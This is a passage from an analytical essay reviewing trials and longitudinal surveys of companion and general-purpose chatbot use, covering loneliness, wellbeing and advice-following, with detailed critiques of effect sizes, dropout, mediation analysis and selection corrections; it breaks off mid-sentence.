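Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games every day for 21 days. The word games were also a daily task on a screen and took similar time, so a difference between the groups would come from the companionship and not from the routine. The researchers measured loneliness, self-esteem, social health and the desire for company several times during the trial. They found no significant effect of the chatbot on social health or relationships.

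With about 90 people in each group, an unadjusted comparison would usually miss an effect smaller than 0.4 SD. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers also asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive. This was reasonable, but it probably prevented the kind of conversation that lonely users seek out, which would have reduced both the benefit and the risk of attachment.

Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano found that people assigned word games were more likely to have carried on than people assigned the companion (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 2026). In the UBC trial, the students who had texted with a person were the most likely to continue, ahead of those who had used Sam. These findings make it less likely that an average person will form a habit after a few weeks with a companion chatbot. They are weak evidence about people who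 seek one out, because the researchers chose who got the chatbot.

### When the control group also talks to a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a much larger trial on personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people representative of the UK. Most discussed a health, career or relationship problem for 20 minutes with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while about one in nine talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, roughly 95% reported how they were and whether they had followed the advice.

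The chatbot gave advice to both groups. Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who discussed hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, life satisfaction and symptoms into one wellbeing score, in units close to a standard deviation. Immediately after the conversation, the problem group scored 0.09 lower than the hobbies group. At the follow-up, it scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

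This result is precise, but it shows only that talking to GPT-4o about a problem is no better for people three weeks later than talking to it about gardening. It can't show whether either conversation helped, because everyone talked to GPT-4o. According to the paper's discussion section, the conversations gave people a temporary boost whatever the subject, so the advice group's lower score just afterwards probably reflects a smaller boost rather than a fall.

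The comparison is more useful for judging harm. At the follow-up, about 6 to 8% of people had crossed the usual screening threshold for depression or anxiety, or had clearly worse symptoms. The rate was about the same in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies. If a company followed its users for three weeks without a comparison group, it or its critics might blame the chatbot for all of these cases.

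Luettgau and colleagues also varied what the chatbot knew and how it behaved. Half of the people who discussed problems had a chatbot with access to their personal details and earlier answers. They were slightly more likely to follow its advice than those whose chatbot lacked these details (77.7% against 73.6%), and scored 0.05 higher on wellbeing at the follow-up. They still scored no higher than the hobbies group. People who followed advice also improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. Those who followed advice about hobbies improved more too, so people who act on suggestions may simply have been ready to make a change.

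The trial had safeguards that ordinary ChatGPT users did not have at the time. A second model checked each reply and blocked any it classified as harmful, which would otherwise have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants. A single conversation also can't reproduce the effects of discussing the same marriage with a chatbot every night for a year.

People's reports of following advice may overstate the chatbot's influence, since someone it told to walk more may have been planning to anyway. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), one group discussed a decision about donating money with a chatbot, another discussed it with a person, and a third got no advice. People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also as more sycophantic, but the three groups' donations did not differ. The study measured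 a single choice about money, not wellbeing, but it is another case in which people's approval of the chatbot did not match what they did.

### How relief every day can leave no lasting gain

De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot eased loneliness every day for a week, while the UBC trial found no gain after two weeks. These findings can both be right, because the first study asked people how they felt minutes after a conversation and the second compared answers to the standard loneliness scale two weeks apart. A chatbot could briefly ease loneliness each day without making people less lonely at the end of two weeks.

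The size of any lasting gain depends on how much of the relief survives until the next day. Let $r$ be the fall in loneliness from one conversation and $k$ the share of it that is left just before the next one. If people talk every day and each day's relief fades at the same rate, the lasting benefit $B$ builds up towards

$$B = r(k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots) = \frac{rk}{1-k}$$

In the week-long experiment, $r$ was 5.9 points. If a tenth of the relief lasts overnight, people eventually start each day 0.7 points less lonely (about 0.02 SD). If half of it lasts, they start each day 5.9 points less lonely (0.20 SD). The UBC trial could at best detect a difference of about 0.2 SD. Its result therefore makes it unlikely that half or more of the relief lasts overnight, but doesn't distinguish a tenth from none.

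The relief also covers little of the day. If it lasts for two of 16 waking hours, a fall of 5.9 points averages 0.7 of a point over the day, which is too small for any of these trials to detect.

A likely reason for the fading is that talking to a chatbot doesn't change a person's circumstances. Someone who feels lonely because all their friends live in another city will still be far from them the next day. Texting with a fellow student can change a person's circumstances, at least for the third of the pairs who swapped contact details.

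The value of temporary relief depends on what one means by wellbeing. If wellbeing means good mood, an easier 15 minutes every evening improves it, just as a good television programme does. If it means functioning well, relief matters little unless it leads to better functioning, and it could do harm if it reduces the motivation to seek company. In the Harvard Gazette podcast, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein argues that relief that is gone by the next morning is what one would expect of an addictive technology. That is a reasonable worry about people who already depend on a chatbot, and a trial that pays them to stop for a while can test it more directly. The trials so far show that relief fades, but so do many pleasures that aren't addictive.

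De Freitas also says on the podcast that the loneliest people get the most relief. Before-and-after scores exaggerate this pattern, because people with unusually high loneliness scores at the start tend to score lower the second time whatever they do in between. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to show that the loneliest people improve the most relative to equally lonely people who had no chatbot.

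### Apps built to improve wellbeing

Trials of apps designed to improve mental health have found larger and longer benefits. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, a phone app with a chatbot called Sunnie. The app asks users how they feel, discusses it briefly and then recommends coping strategies from wellbeing research. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American campuses either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to continue with their college's existing support. Students with the app reported better mood and a stronger sense of belonging than those without it.

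Existing support is the right comparison for a college that is thinking of buying the app. But the comparison can't separate the chatbot's effect from the benefit of thinking about one's feelings twice a week, or from the expectation that a wellbeing app will help. Including a group that wrote a journal twice a week would have helped to separate them. Students who are given an app to use also have more reasons to drop out than students who aren't asked to do anything.

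In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 American adults to four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot for treating mental illness, or to a waiting list. The participants, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms, had major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of all three conditions fell more with Therabot than on the waiting list.

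Most coverage instead gives the average fall in users' symptoms. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports falls of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders. These percentages are changes from users' own starting scores. Some of that fall would probably have happened without treatment, so Therabot's effect is only the part that exceeds the waiting-list group's improvement. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are waiting, and some put off seeking other help.

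The researchers who ran the trial had also built Therabot, according to the Geisel School of Medicine's *Dr. Nicholas Jacobson leads Dartmouth research team to develop Therabot* (2025). This is common with new treatments and doesn't make the result wrong. But developers know how to get the best out of their own product, and they choose the outcomes and the comparison. A trial by another group that compared Therabot with a different kind of therapy would be a harder test.

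Even if these benefits hold up, they don't automatically extend to general-purpose assistants. Therabot's developers trained it on conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy and other evidence-based methods, and it prompted people to use it. ChatGPT and Claude mostly respond to whatever their users bring up. Heinz and colleagues note that companion chatbots are "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

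A developer might try to close that gap by instructing an ordinary model to act more like a therapist. Luettgau and colleagues tested a version of this. Some participants talked to GPT-4o with instructions that drew on cognitive behavioural therapy and goal-setting, and others talked to it with minimal instructions. The two groups' wellbeing did not differ right after the conversation or at the follow-up. This shows that such instructions aren't enough by themselves, but they could still be useful, since one 20-minute conversation is a much smaller dose than four weeks of Therabot.

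The participants differ as well. People with major depression have high symptom scores that can fall a long way. Most users of a general-purpose assistant have lower scores, and halving a score of 2 out of 12 on the PHQ-4 would lower it by only one point. The people most likely to benefit are also those an unsupervised chatbot could harm most. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Heinz says that much critical work remains before generative AI can treat people, and his team warns that without clinician oversight such chatbots can be dangerous to someone in a crisis. Someone in a crisis who uses a general-purpose assistant at home has no clinician following the conversation.

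## Trials that take the assistant away

Most of the trials described so far gave people a chatbot and asked them to use it. Fewer people fit that design every year, because many already use an assistant daily. Someone who has asked ChatGPT every practical question for two years may have stopped calling her brother for advice about the car, and a trial that starts newcomers on five minutes of chat a day can't show how that has affected her. A deactivation trial can show part of the effect. Researchers pay a random group of a product's existing users to stop for a time and compare them with users who continue.

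Let $Y(1,1)$ be the loneliness score of someone who has used an assistant for years and still does. Let $Y(1,0)$ be her score if she stops for two weeks, and $Y(0,0)$ the score she would have had if she had never started. The whole effect of taking up the assistant is

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)] + [Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)]$$

A deactivation trial estimates the part of the effect that goes away when use stops. It misses the lasting effects of past use, such as a friendship that lapsed. If a user's wellbeing score is 2.30 now, 2.22 after two weeks without the assistant, and would have been 2.10 had she never started, the trial measures 0.08 of a total effect of 0.20. Experiments on current users can't measure the remaining 0.12, because researchers can't undo past use.

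Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes the same distinction between joining and quitting. A girl who has learned from years of social media to compare herself with others may keep doing so during three weeks without it, so quitting might help her less than joining hurt her. With an assistant, a break could also look worse than never having started, because losing a tool one has built a job around is disruptive.

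### Facebook before two elections

Economists ran deactivation trials on social media before anyone tried them on chatbots. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those people spent more time offline, including watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views, and their subjective wellbeing rose. Afterwards they used Facebook less than before and valued it less, which suggests that the payment people ask for to give up a habit can overstate what it is worth to them.

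*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much larger trial that academics and Meta researchers ran together before the 2020 election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week.

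The control group's one-week break is the clever part of the design. If its members had carried on as usual, they would have known they weren't giving anything up, and might have answered the surveys differently or lost interest in them. Because everyone took a break, both groups saw themselves as taking part in a study about quitting, and only the length of the break and the size of the payment differed.

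People who stayed off Facebook improved by 0.060 SD on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Those who stayed off Instagram improved by 0.041 SD, which was not statistically significant after correction for the study's many other outcomes. The average gain on the individual questions was equivalent to one person in 26 answering "often" instead of "sometimes" when asked how much of the time they felt happy.

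That trial also gives reason to be cautious about self-reports and correlations. When Allcott and colleagues analysed the same data in the usual non-experimental ways, the results were wrong in unpredictable directions. Among participants whose phones they tracked, leaving Facebook cut time on Facebook by 37 minutes a day but total app time by only 9, because people moved to other apps. People who left Instagram shifted all of the freed time to other apps. The 2018 trial, which relied on self-reports, had found a larger shift to offline activities.

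### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied the method to AI assistants. Lead author Dora Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that earlier experiments had mostly studied people starting to use AI, while her team wanted to learn about sustained use. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

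The 625 participants were American ChatGPT users recruited on Prolific. They used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had done so for at least a month, and were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent use. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. The trial therefore concerns ordinary use of a general-purpose assistant, unlike most of the trials in earlier sections.

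Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 306 people to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to avoid them for one day. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The block covered assistants in general, so people gave up whichever ones they were using, and the trial didn't test a particular model.

The researchers surveyed everyone before the break and four times during it, sent short daily questionnaires, and followed up two weeks after it ended. The table shows how the 14-day group differed from the one-day group.

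| Outcome | Difference, in SDs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.099 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.164 | 0.047, corrected |
| Social support | +0.104 | 0.037, corrected |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.183 | 0.037, corrected |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.137 | 0.066, corrected |
| Number of people dealt with each day | +0.153 | 0.007 |
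| Time spent socializing each day | +0.130 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.045 | 0.576 |

The fall in loneliness is small, and its p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The researchers measured social support with a version of the Lubben scale, which doesn't count chatbots. The abstract also reports a significant increase in time spent socializing, but the average difference over the two weeks was not significant. The gap between the groups did widen significantly, by about 0.02 SD a day, as one would expect if people took some days to find other ways of getting things done.

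Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in mood or general wellbeing, but the trial could easily have missed a gain in mood as large as the one from leaving Facebook. At the follow-up, the 14-day group's mood was 0.076 SD better, with an interval from about 0.07 worse to 0.22 better. Hours of work didn't change, but the trial didn't measure output, so people may have got less done in the same time.

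The follow-up result is harder to interpret. If an assistant makes people lonelier by replacing other people, the gap should shrink once they have the assistant back, but the estimated gap grew. The two figures come from different statistical models and their intervals overlap widely, so the growth may be noise. Some people may also have kept the habit of asking friends. The 14-day group reported still using AI much less (0.43 SD), but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use didn't differ significantly.

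Feelings of competence and autonomy were each 0.18 SD higher in the 14-day group at the follow-up, though neither had differed significantly at the end of the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these gains take time to develop. People may also have felt capable and free because they had just got their tools back.

### Asking people instead of the machine

The proposed explanation is that assistants displace conversations with other people, even when users have no emotional attachment to the chatbot. Someone who asks a sister for practical advice, such as which vacuum cleaner to buy, also hears how she is. If they ask an assistant instead, that conversation doesn't happen, and neither person notices.

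In the trial's final survey, the 14-day group described in their own words how their social lives had changed. In 41.5% of the answers people reported an improvement, in 42.3% little or no change, and in 8.8% something worse or mixed. Only 7.7%, about 20 people, explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking a relative for a recipe. If they accounted for the whole average reduction in loneliness, each would have to have become about 1.3 SD less lonely, which is hard to believe. Either many others did the same without mentioning it, or most of the effect came from something else. Some people wrote that they had more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%), and others that they were more present in conversation (8.5%).

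The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that doesn't. The part that passes through is a product:

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

Here $a$ is the effect of the break on socializing after one week, and $b$ is how much less lonely people were at the end for each extra SD of socializing. If the break raised socializing by 0.13 SD, and each SD went with 0.19 SD less loneliness, the indirect effect would be a 0.025 SD fall in loneliness, which matches the published estimate for time spent socializing. The estimate for satisfaction with social contact was a fall of 0.054.

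Random assignment prevents confounding of $a$ but not of $b$, since a visit from an old friend will make someone socialize more and feel less lonely with or without ChatGPT. The interval for the estimate for time spent socializing also barely excludes zero, running from 0.057 to 0.001. The estimate for satisfaction is larger, but being satisfied with one's social life is so close to not feeling lonely that the two may partly measure the same thing. Zhao and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say only that changes in social contact "may" have contributed. The analysis shows that their explanation fits the data, but several other explanations would too.

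If an assistant harmed people by using up their time, those who gave up two hours a day should have gained more than those who gave up 15 minutes. But daily minutes, which people estimated themselves, made no measurable difference (an interaction of 0.002, p = 0.965). Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (−0.109, p = 0.021). The researchers suggest that an assistant becomes part of people's routines over the years. That fits with the idea that the harm comes from people asking each other fewer questions, since a question that takes ChatGPT one minute might have started a half-hour conversation. But people who signed up early differ from later users in many ways, and the trial didn't assign sign-up dates.

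*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence for the same mechanism. In the study, 248 knowledge workers read short invented scenarios about a task, some of which involved using AI, and rated how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help. They were less inclined to ask after the scenarios with AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming, and it was smaller when colleagues could see the AI use. These are stated intentions in imagined situations, and people may act differently at work.

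Losing some contact with other people isn't always harmful. Chow and colleagues point out that routine questions interrupt the people who answer them, and that an assistant may spare colleagues who are already overloaded. Zhao's trial measured effects only on the person who stopped using AI, not on the brother or colleague they phoned. The people called may have enjoyed it, if the UBC researchers are right that people need to give support as well as receive it.

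### Payment, dropout and compliance

Both groups earned the same weekly rate for staying off AI, $80 in total for the 14-day group and $5.71 for the one-day group. People who earned $80 for giving up ChatGPT may have felt they ought to report that it did them good. The money could also have paid for an evening out with friends, most likely after the break. Either effect would probably have improved mood as well, and mood didn't detectably improve. This is only weak evidence against them, though, because the trial could have missed a modest gain.

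Dropout is a more serious problem. In the 14-day group, 85.9% of people finished the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day control group. Giving the control group a short break is meant to prevent this, and it mostly did in the Facebook and Instagram trials, where the gap was about two percentage points. One likely reason for the larger gap here is that Zhao's team paid the long-break group 14 times as much as the control group, while Allcott's team paid it six times as much. After their one day, people in Zhao's control group had only the survey fees, $22.25 for the whole study, as an incentive to keep answering.

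If the one-day group had finished at the same rate as the other, about 37 more of its members would have answered the final survey. If the break had no effect and their absence caused the whole difference of 0.099 SD, then by a rough calculation their loneliness would have to have fallen by about 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed. Loneliness scores seldom move that much in two weeks, so dropout probably doesn't explain the entire result. But if the missing people's loneliness had fallen by just 0.1 SD more than that of the people who stayed, the result would no longer be statistically significant.

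Zhao and colleagues handled dropout by including the answers that people gave before they left in their main analysis. As a check, they also gave more weight to finishers who resembled the dropouts, and got estimates of similar size and direction. Both methods correct for differences that the researchers measured, but not for dropout caused by something that happened during the fortnight, such as a new relationship that made people less lonely and too busy for surveys.

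That check also answers the objection that the researchers changed their analysis. They had preregistered a comparison of scores at the end of the break, adjusted for scores at the start, but the published result comes from a model that uses every survey and also adjusts for age and other characteristics. Freedom to choose among analyses matters most when a result only just passes the significance threshold, as this one does. The check uses nearly the planned analysis, and the researchers report that leaving out the added adjustments also made little difference. They don't give p-values for these checks in the main text. They also didn't correct the loneliness result for multiple tests, because they had preregistered it as a separate prediction. Correcting for just the two outcomes they treated this way, loneliness and mood, would have doubled the p-value to 0.056.

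The sample was also too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. Repeated surveys made the trial more sensitive than the plan assumed, but when a small study finds a small effect that just reaches significance, the estimate is more often too high than too low.

Imperfect compliance probably has the opposite effect, making the estimate too small. Among people who finished, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break. The researchers could detect any ChatGPT message sent from a participant's account, but they would have known about a rival's app opened on a phone only if the participant admitted it. They compared the groups as assigned, so cheating makes the groups more alike. If the people who broke the rules got no benefit, the effect on those who kept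 them would be nearer 0.12 SD.

An OpenAI grant for mental health research partly funded the study and helped pay the participants. The researchers say they chose ChatGPT before they received the money and that OpenAI had no role in the work. The result was not favorable to OpenAI.

### Who stopped, and what a fortnight can show

iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*, an Argentine press report, lists most of these limits and concludes that the study does not prove that AI causes loneliness in daily life. That is a little too strict. The groups differed by chance alone at the start, so subject to the worries about dropout and payment, the trial is real evidence that using AI made these people slightly lonelier than two weeks without it. How far this extends to anyone else is much less certain.

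The participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A programmer whose job depends on it would have refused, and someone who confides in ChatGPT every night and dreads losing it probably would have too. The trial therefore provides little evidence about emotional dependence, even though taking the chatbot away would be the most direct way to test for it. The participants may also have included people who already suspected they used AI too much and wanted a reason to stop, and they might benefit more from a break than most users would.

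Each participant also stopped alone, while friends and colleagues kept using their assistants. Felton argues that this is the main reason trials of quitting social media can't settle what its mass adoption did, since a teenager who quits still lives among people who haven't. Similarly, an office worker who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks can ask the woman at the next desk, but she may tell him to ask ChatGPT, and she still won't bring her own questions to him. If the whole office stopped, people might talk far more than his two weeks would suggest, but they might also be much more irritated, because everyone would be asking questions at once with no quicker way to get answers.

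## Surveys that follow users for months

People who depend heavily on a chatbot are unlikely to give it up for $40 a week, so a deactivation trial mostly misses them. A survey can include them because it doesn't ask anyone to change their chatbot use. Researchers ask the same people the same questions every few months and track how their chatbot use and loneliness change. Two recent surveys ran for about a year, while none of the chatbot trials described so far had people use a chatbot for more than six weeks. But people in a survey decide how much to use a chatbot, so self-selection can affect every result.

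### Working out which came first

A single survey can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people are more likely to use them. Repeated surveys can give better evidence because researchers can see which change came first and compare each person's answers with their earlier ones.

Imagine that Anna and Ben answer a survey four times, four months apart. Each time, they report how many days a month they talk to a chatbot for company and how isolated they feel on a scale from 1 to 7.

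| | January | May | September | January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's days with a chatbot | 10 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Anna's isolation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben's days with a chatbot | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben's isolation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In May, Anna talks to a chatbot on ten more days than Ben and feels three points more isolated. This doesn't show that chatbot use made her lonelier, because she may always have been lonelier than Ben. Changes within each person are better evidence. In September, both use a chatbot on six more days than before, and four months later both feel one point more isolated. Anna's shyness can't explain this rise, because she was just as shy in May. If isolation had risen in September and chatbot use the following January, the same reasoning would suggest that loneliness leads to chatbot use.

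With many people, researchers can test both directions at once by fitting two equations, a method called lagged panel analysis:

$$L_{i,t} = a_i + b\,U_{i,t-1} + c\,L_{i,t-1}$$

$$U_{i,t} = d_i + e\,L_{i,t-1} + f\,U_{i,t-1}$$

Here $L_{i,t}$ is the loneliness of person $i$ at survey $t$, and $U_{i,t}$ is their chatbot use. The terms $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the person's usual levels of loneliness and use, which account for everything about them that stays the same. The coefficient $b$ measures whether heavier use than usual comes before more loneliness than usual, and $e$ measures whether more loneliness than usual comes before heavier use than usual. Researchers need at least three surveys to separate a person's usual levels from their changes.

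Factors that change over time can still distort the results, as a breakup could in the ChatGPT trial. If Anna learned in August that her closest friend would move abroad in November, the move could explain both her extra chatbot use in September and her isolation in January.

The gap between surveys matters too, because a survey every four months will miss an effect that builds up and fades within a month. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026), which studied internet use in general, surveyed 753 Finnish adults six times. When people had more trouble than usual controlling their internet use, they were also lonelier than usual, but neither problem predicted the other six or twelve months later. The two may affect each other too quickly for these surveys to detect, or something else, such as a bad month at work, may worsen both.

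### A year of surveys in four countries

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the UBC trial with first-year students, surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, and the rest in Canada and Australia. Their average age was 40. Of these, 979 completed all four surveys and 466 completed three. The other 704 answered only once or twice, so they contribute little or nothing to estimates of how people change.

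At each survey, people reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. These included companionship, regular social conversation and advice on life decisions, so someone who asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs would count. Participants used whichever chatbots they liked, so the results don't describe any one model. Only 26% to 30% reported any social use at each survey, so the estimates depend largely on a minority whose use changed.

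Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others over the past four months, and with a broader measure of social connection. On both measures, people who felt lonelier or less connected used chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Increased social use also predicted more emotional isolation at the next survey, but it did not significantly predict lower social connection.

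Folk and Dunn would have concluded that chatbots may make people lonelier if they had used only the isolation question, and that lonely people turn to chatbots without detectable harm if they had used only the broader measure. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to how stable the two measures are. A feeling of isolation can shift in a few months, but a sense of being connected to others is closer to a person's self-image, which she wouldn't expect a chatbot to change.

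That is plausible, but there are less interesting explanations. As in the comparison of a chatbot with YouTube, a significant result and a non-significant one can come from effects of about the same size. A single question is also noisier than a measure that combines several answers, and noise can create a false effect. Suppose Anna's isolation was really a 6 in September, but she happened to answer 5. She was using a chatbot a lot because she felt that isolated. If she answers 6 in January, her isolation will seem to have risen after heavy chatbot use, though it hasn't changed. A less noisy measure would produce fewer of these false rises, so noise alone could make an effect appear on the isolation question but not on the broader measure.

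Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, including moving home, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. A breakup tended to lower people's sense of connection four months later, but none of these events predicted more chatbot use. This makes it less likely that breakups explain the results, since a confounder has to affect both loneliness and chatbot use. Gradually losing touch with a friend or worsening depression could still affect both, and a list of major events would probably miss them.

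The estimated effects were small. Folk told 404 Media that the effect of chatbot use on later isolation and the effect of isolation on later use were similar in size, and he cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral". The arithmetic supports him. Suppose, hypothetically, that becoming one SD lonelier raises a person's chatbot use by 0.1 SD four months later, and that one SD more use raises loneliness by 0.1 SD four months after that. Eight months on, the original rise has added

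$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01 \text{ SD}$$

to the person's loneliness through the chatbot, which is negligible. A loop would have to be much stronger than this to make people's loneliness feed on itself.

Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about drawing strong conclusions. Their finding that loneliness comes before chatbot use is the better supported of the two, because it held on both measures. It fits the suspicion that the heavy users in the 2025 trial of ChatGPT talked for longer partly because they were lonely.

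### A year on Character.AI

Most of Folk and Dunn's participants reported no social use of AI. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead followed people who already used Character.AI. Dora Zhao, the second author, also led the ChatGPT deactivation trial. The researchers recruited 1,182 American users on Prolific between September 2024 and September 2025 and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Character.AI may have changed its models during that time, but the researchers couldn't check because they had no access to the company's records.

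The researchers measured wellbeing as the average response to six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others. They measured engagement with chatbots as intensity of use, use for companionship, and willingness to share personal matters. The intensity score covers daily minutes, but also how many chatbots people feel able to confide in, whether they feel out of touch without them, and whether they would be sorry to lose them. A high score can therefore reflect something close to emotional dependence as well as long hours.

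The researchers propose that early use leads to continued use, which then lowers wellbeing. They estimated this path by multiplying two links, measured in SDs:

$$0.42 \times (-0.08) \approx -0.03$$

The indirect link between early chatbot use and later wellbeing is the product of two numbers. The first is how much more intensely people used chatbots at the second survey for each extra SD of intensity at the first. The second is how much lower their wellbeing was at the second survey for each extra SD of intensity at that same survey, after adjusting for intensity and wellbeing a year earlier. The product is −0.03 SD, which is statistically significant but tiny. The remaining direct link between early use and later wellbeing was also −0.03 SD but not significant, so the total is about −0.06 SD.

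The evidence for the second link is weaker because the researchers measured use and wellbeing at the same time. People who feel low may chat more that month, which would produce the same association. In a supplementary check, Zhang and colleagues replaced use at the second survey with mixtures of use at the first and second. The link with wellbeing stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier use. This could happen if recent use does the most harm, or if people use chatbots more while they feel low.

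With only two surveys, the researchers also couldn't estimate each person's usual level of wellbeing. Adjusting for the first score accounts for much of the lasting difference between people, but some of it remains in the estimate.

### Does the chatbot displace people?

Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots lower wellbeing mainly by displacing human company. At the second survey, people who scored one standard deviation (SD) higher on intensity spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person. Each additional SD of in-person time was associated with 0.14 SD higher wellbeing. Multiplying these gives an indirect association of about −0.02 SD.

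The researchers asked about time in person only at the second survey, so they know that heavy users saw less of other people than lighter users did, but not whether heavy users' time with others had fallen. A heavy user who had always spent little time with others would count as evidence of displacement, even if the chatbot had replaced only television. Because all three measurements come from the same survey, low mood may also have led people to withdraw from company and turn to the chatbot.

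The abstract goes further and claims that less in-person interaction "mainly explained" the link between chatbots and lower wellbeing, but the paper's figures don't support this. After adjustment for time in person, the link between intensity and wellbeing was −0.06 SD, compared with −0.02 for the path through time in person. Displacement accounts for a little over a quarter of the association. The remaining link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't mean it was zero. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey, it was −0.11 SD and clearly significant.

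The findings about how people use chatbots are more reliable. Among those 331 people, the number who described their relationship with chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217 over the year. People who had used chatbots more intensely at the first survey were more likely to use them for companionship and to confide in them at the second, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had done so at first. This suggests that some people come to use chatbots for companionship without having sought it, although the researchers relied on an AI model to classify the few keywords each person wrote.

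### When 37% come back

Only 37.1% of the participants answered the second survey, a much lower rate than in the trials that lost about a tenth to a quarter of their participants. Most of the others (about 60% of the original group) were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Of the roughly 480 people they could still reach, about nine in ten answered.

Heavier users were less likely to return for the second survey, with the odds 37% lower for each extra SD of intensity at the first. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people at the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned a year later. Because people with higher wellbeing at the first survey were also less likely to return, the published averages can't show how much, if at all, people's life satisfaction fell.

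To correct for this, the researchers used a method developed by the economist James Heckman. It starts with a model that predicts each person's chance of returning, based on their first answers and on how many tasks they had previously completed on Prolific. The method then gives everyone who returned a number, called the inverse Mills ratio:

$$\lambda = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the person's predicted chance of returning, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at the corresponding point. $\lambda$ is 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance of returning and 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance. A person who returned despite a low predicted chance probably had some unmeasured reason for it. If such reasons also affect wellbeing, people with a high $\lambda$ will have unusual wellbeing scores. Including $\lambda$ in the analysis removes this distortion.

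The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection with the outcome. Here that variable has to be the number of previous Prolific tasks. It predicts returning very well, since one SD more roughly doubled the odds. But those who do many surveys at home may also spend less time with others. In the analysis of time spent with others, $\lambda$ was strongly significant, and people who returned despite a low predicted chance of doing so spent more time with others. The correction may have removed a real bias, or it may have picked up a difference between frequent survey-takers and everyone else. Either way, the people who returned were unusual in how much time they spent with others, the outcome on which the claim about displacement depends.

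A rough calculation shows how much the missing people could matter. The estimated link between intensity and wellbeing among those who returned was −0.08 SD, and the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. If the link among the missing 63% were a small positive one of 0.05 SD, the two would cancel out:

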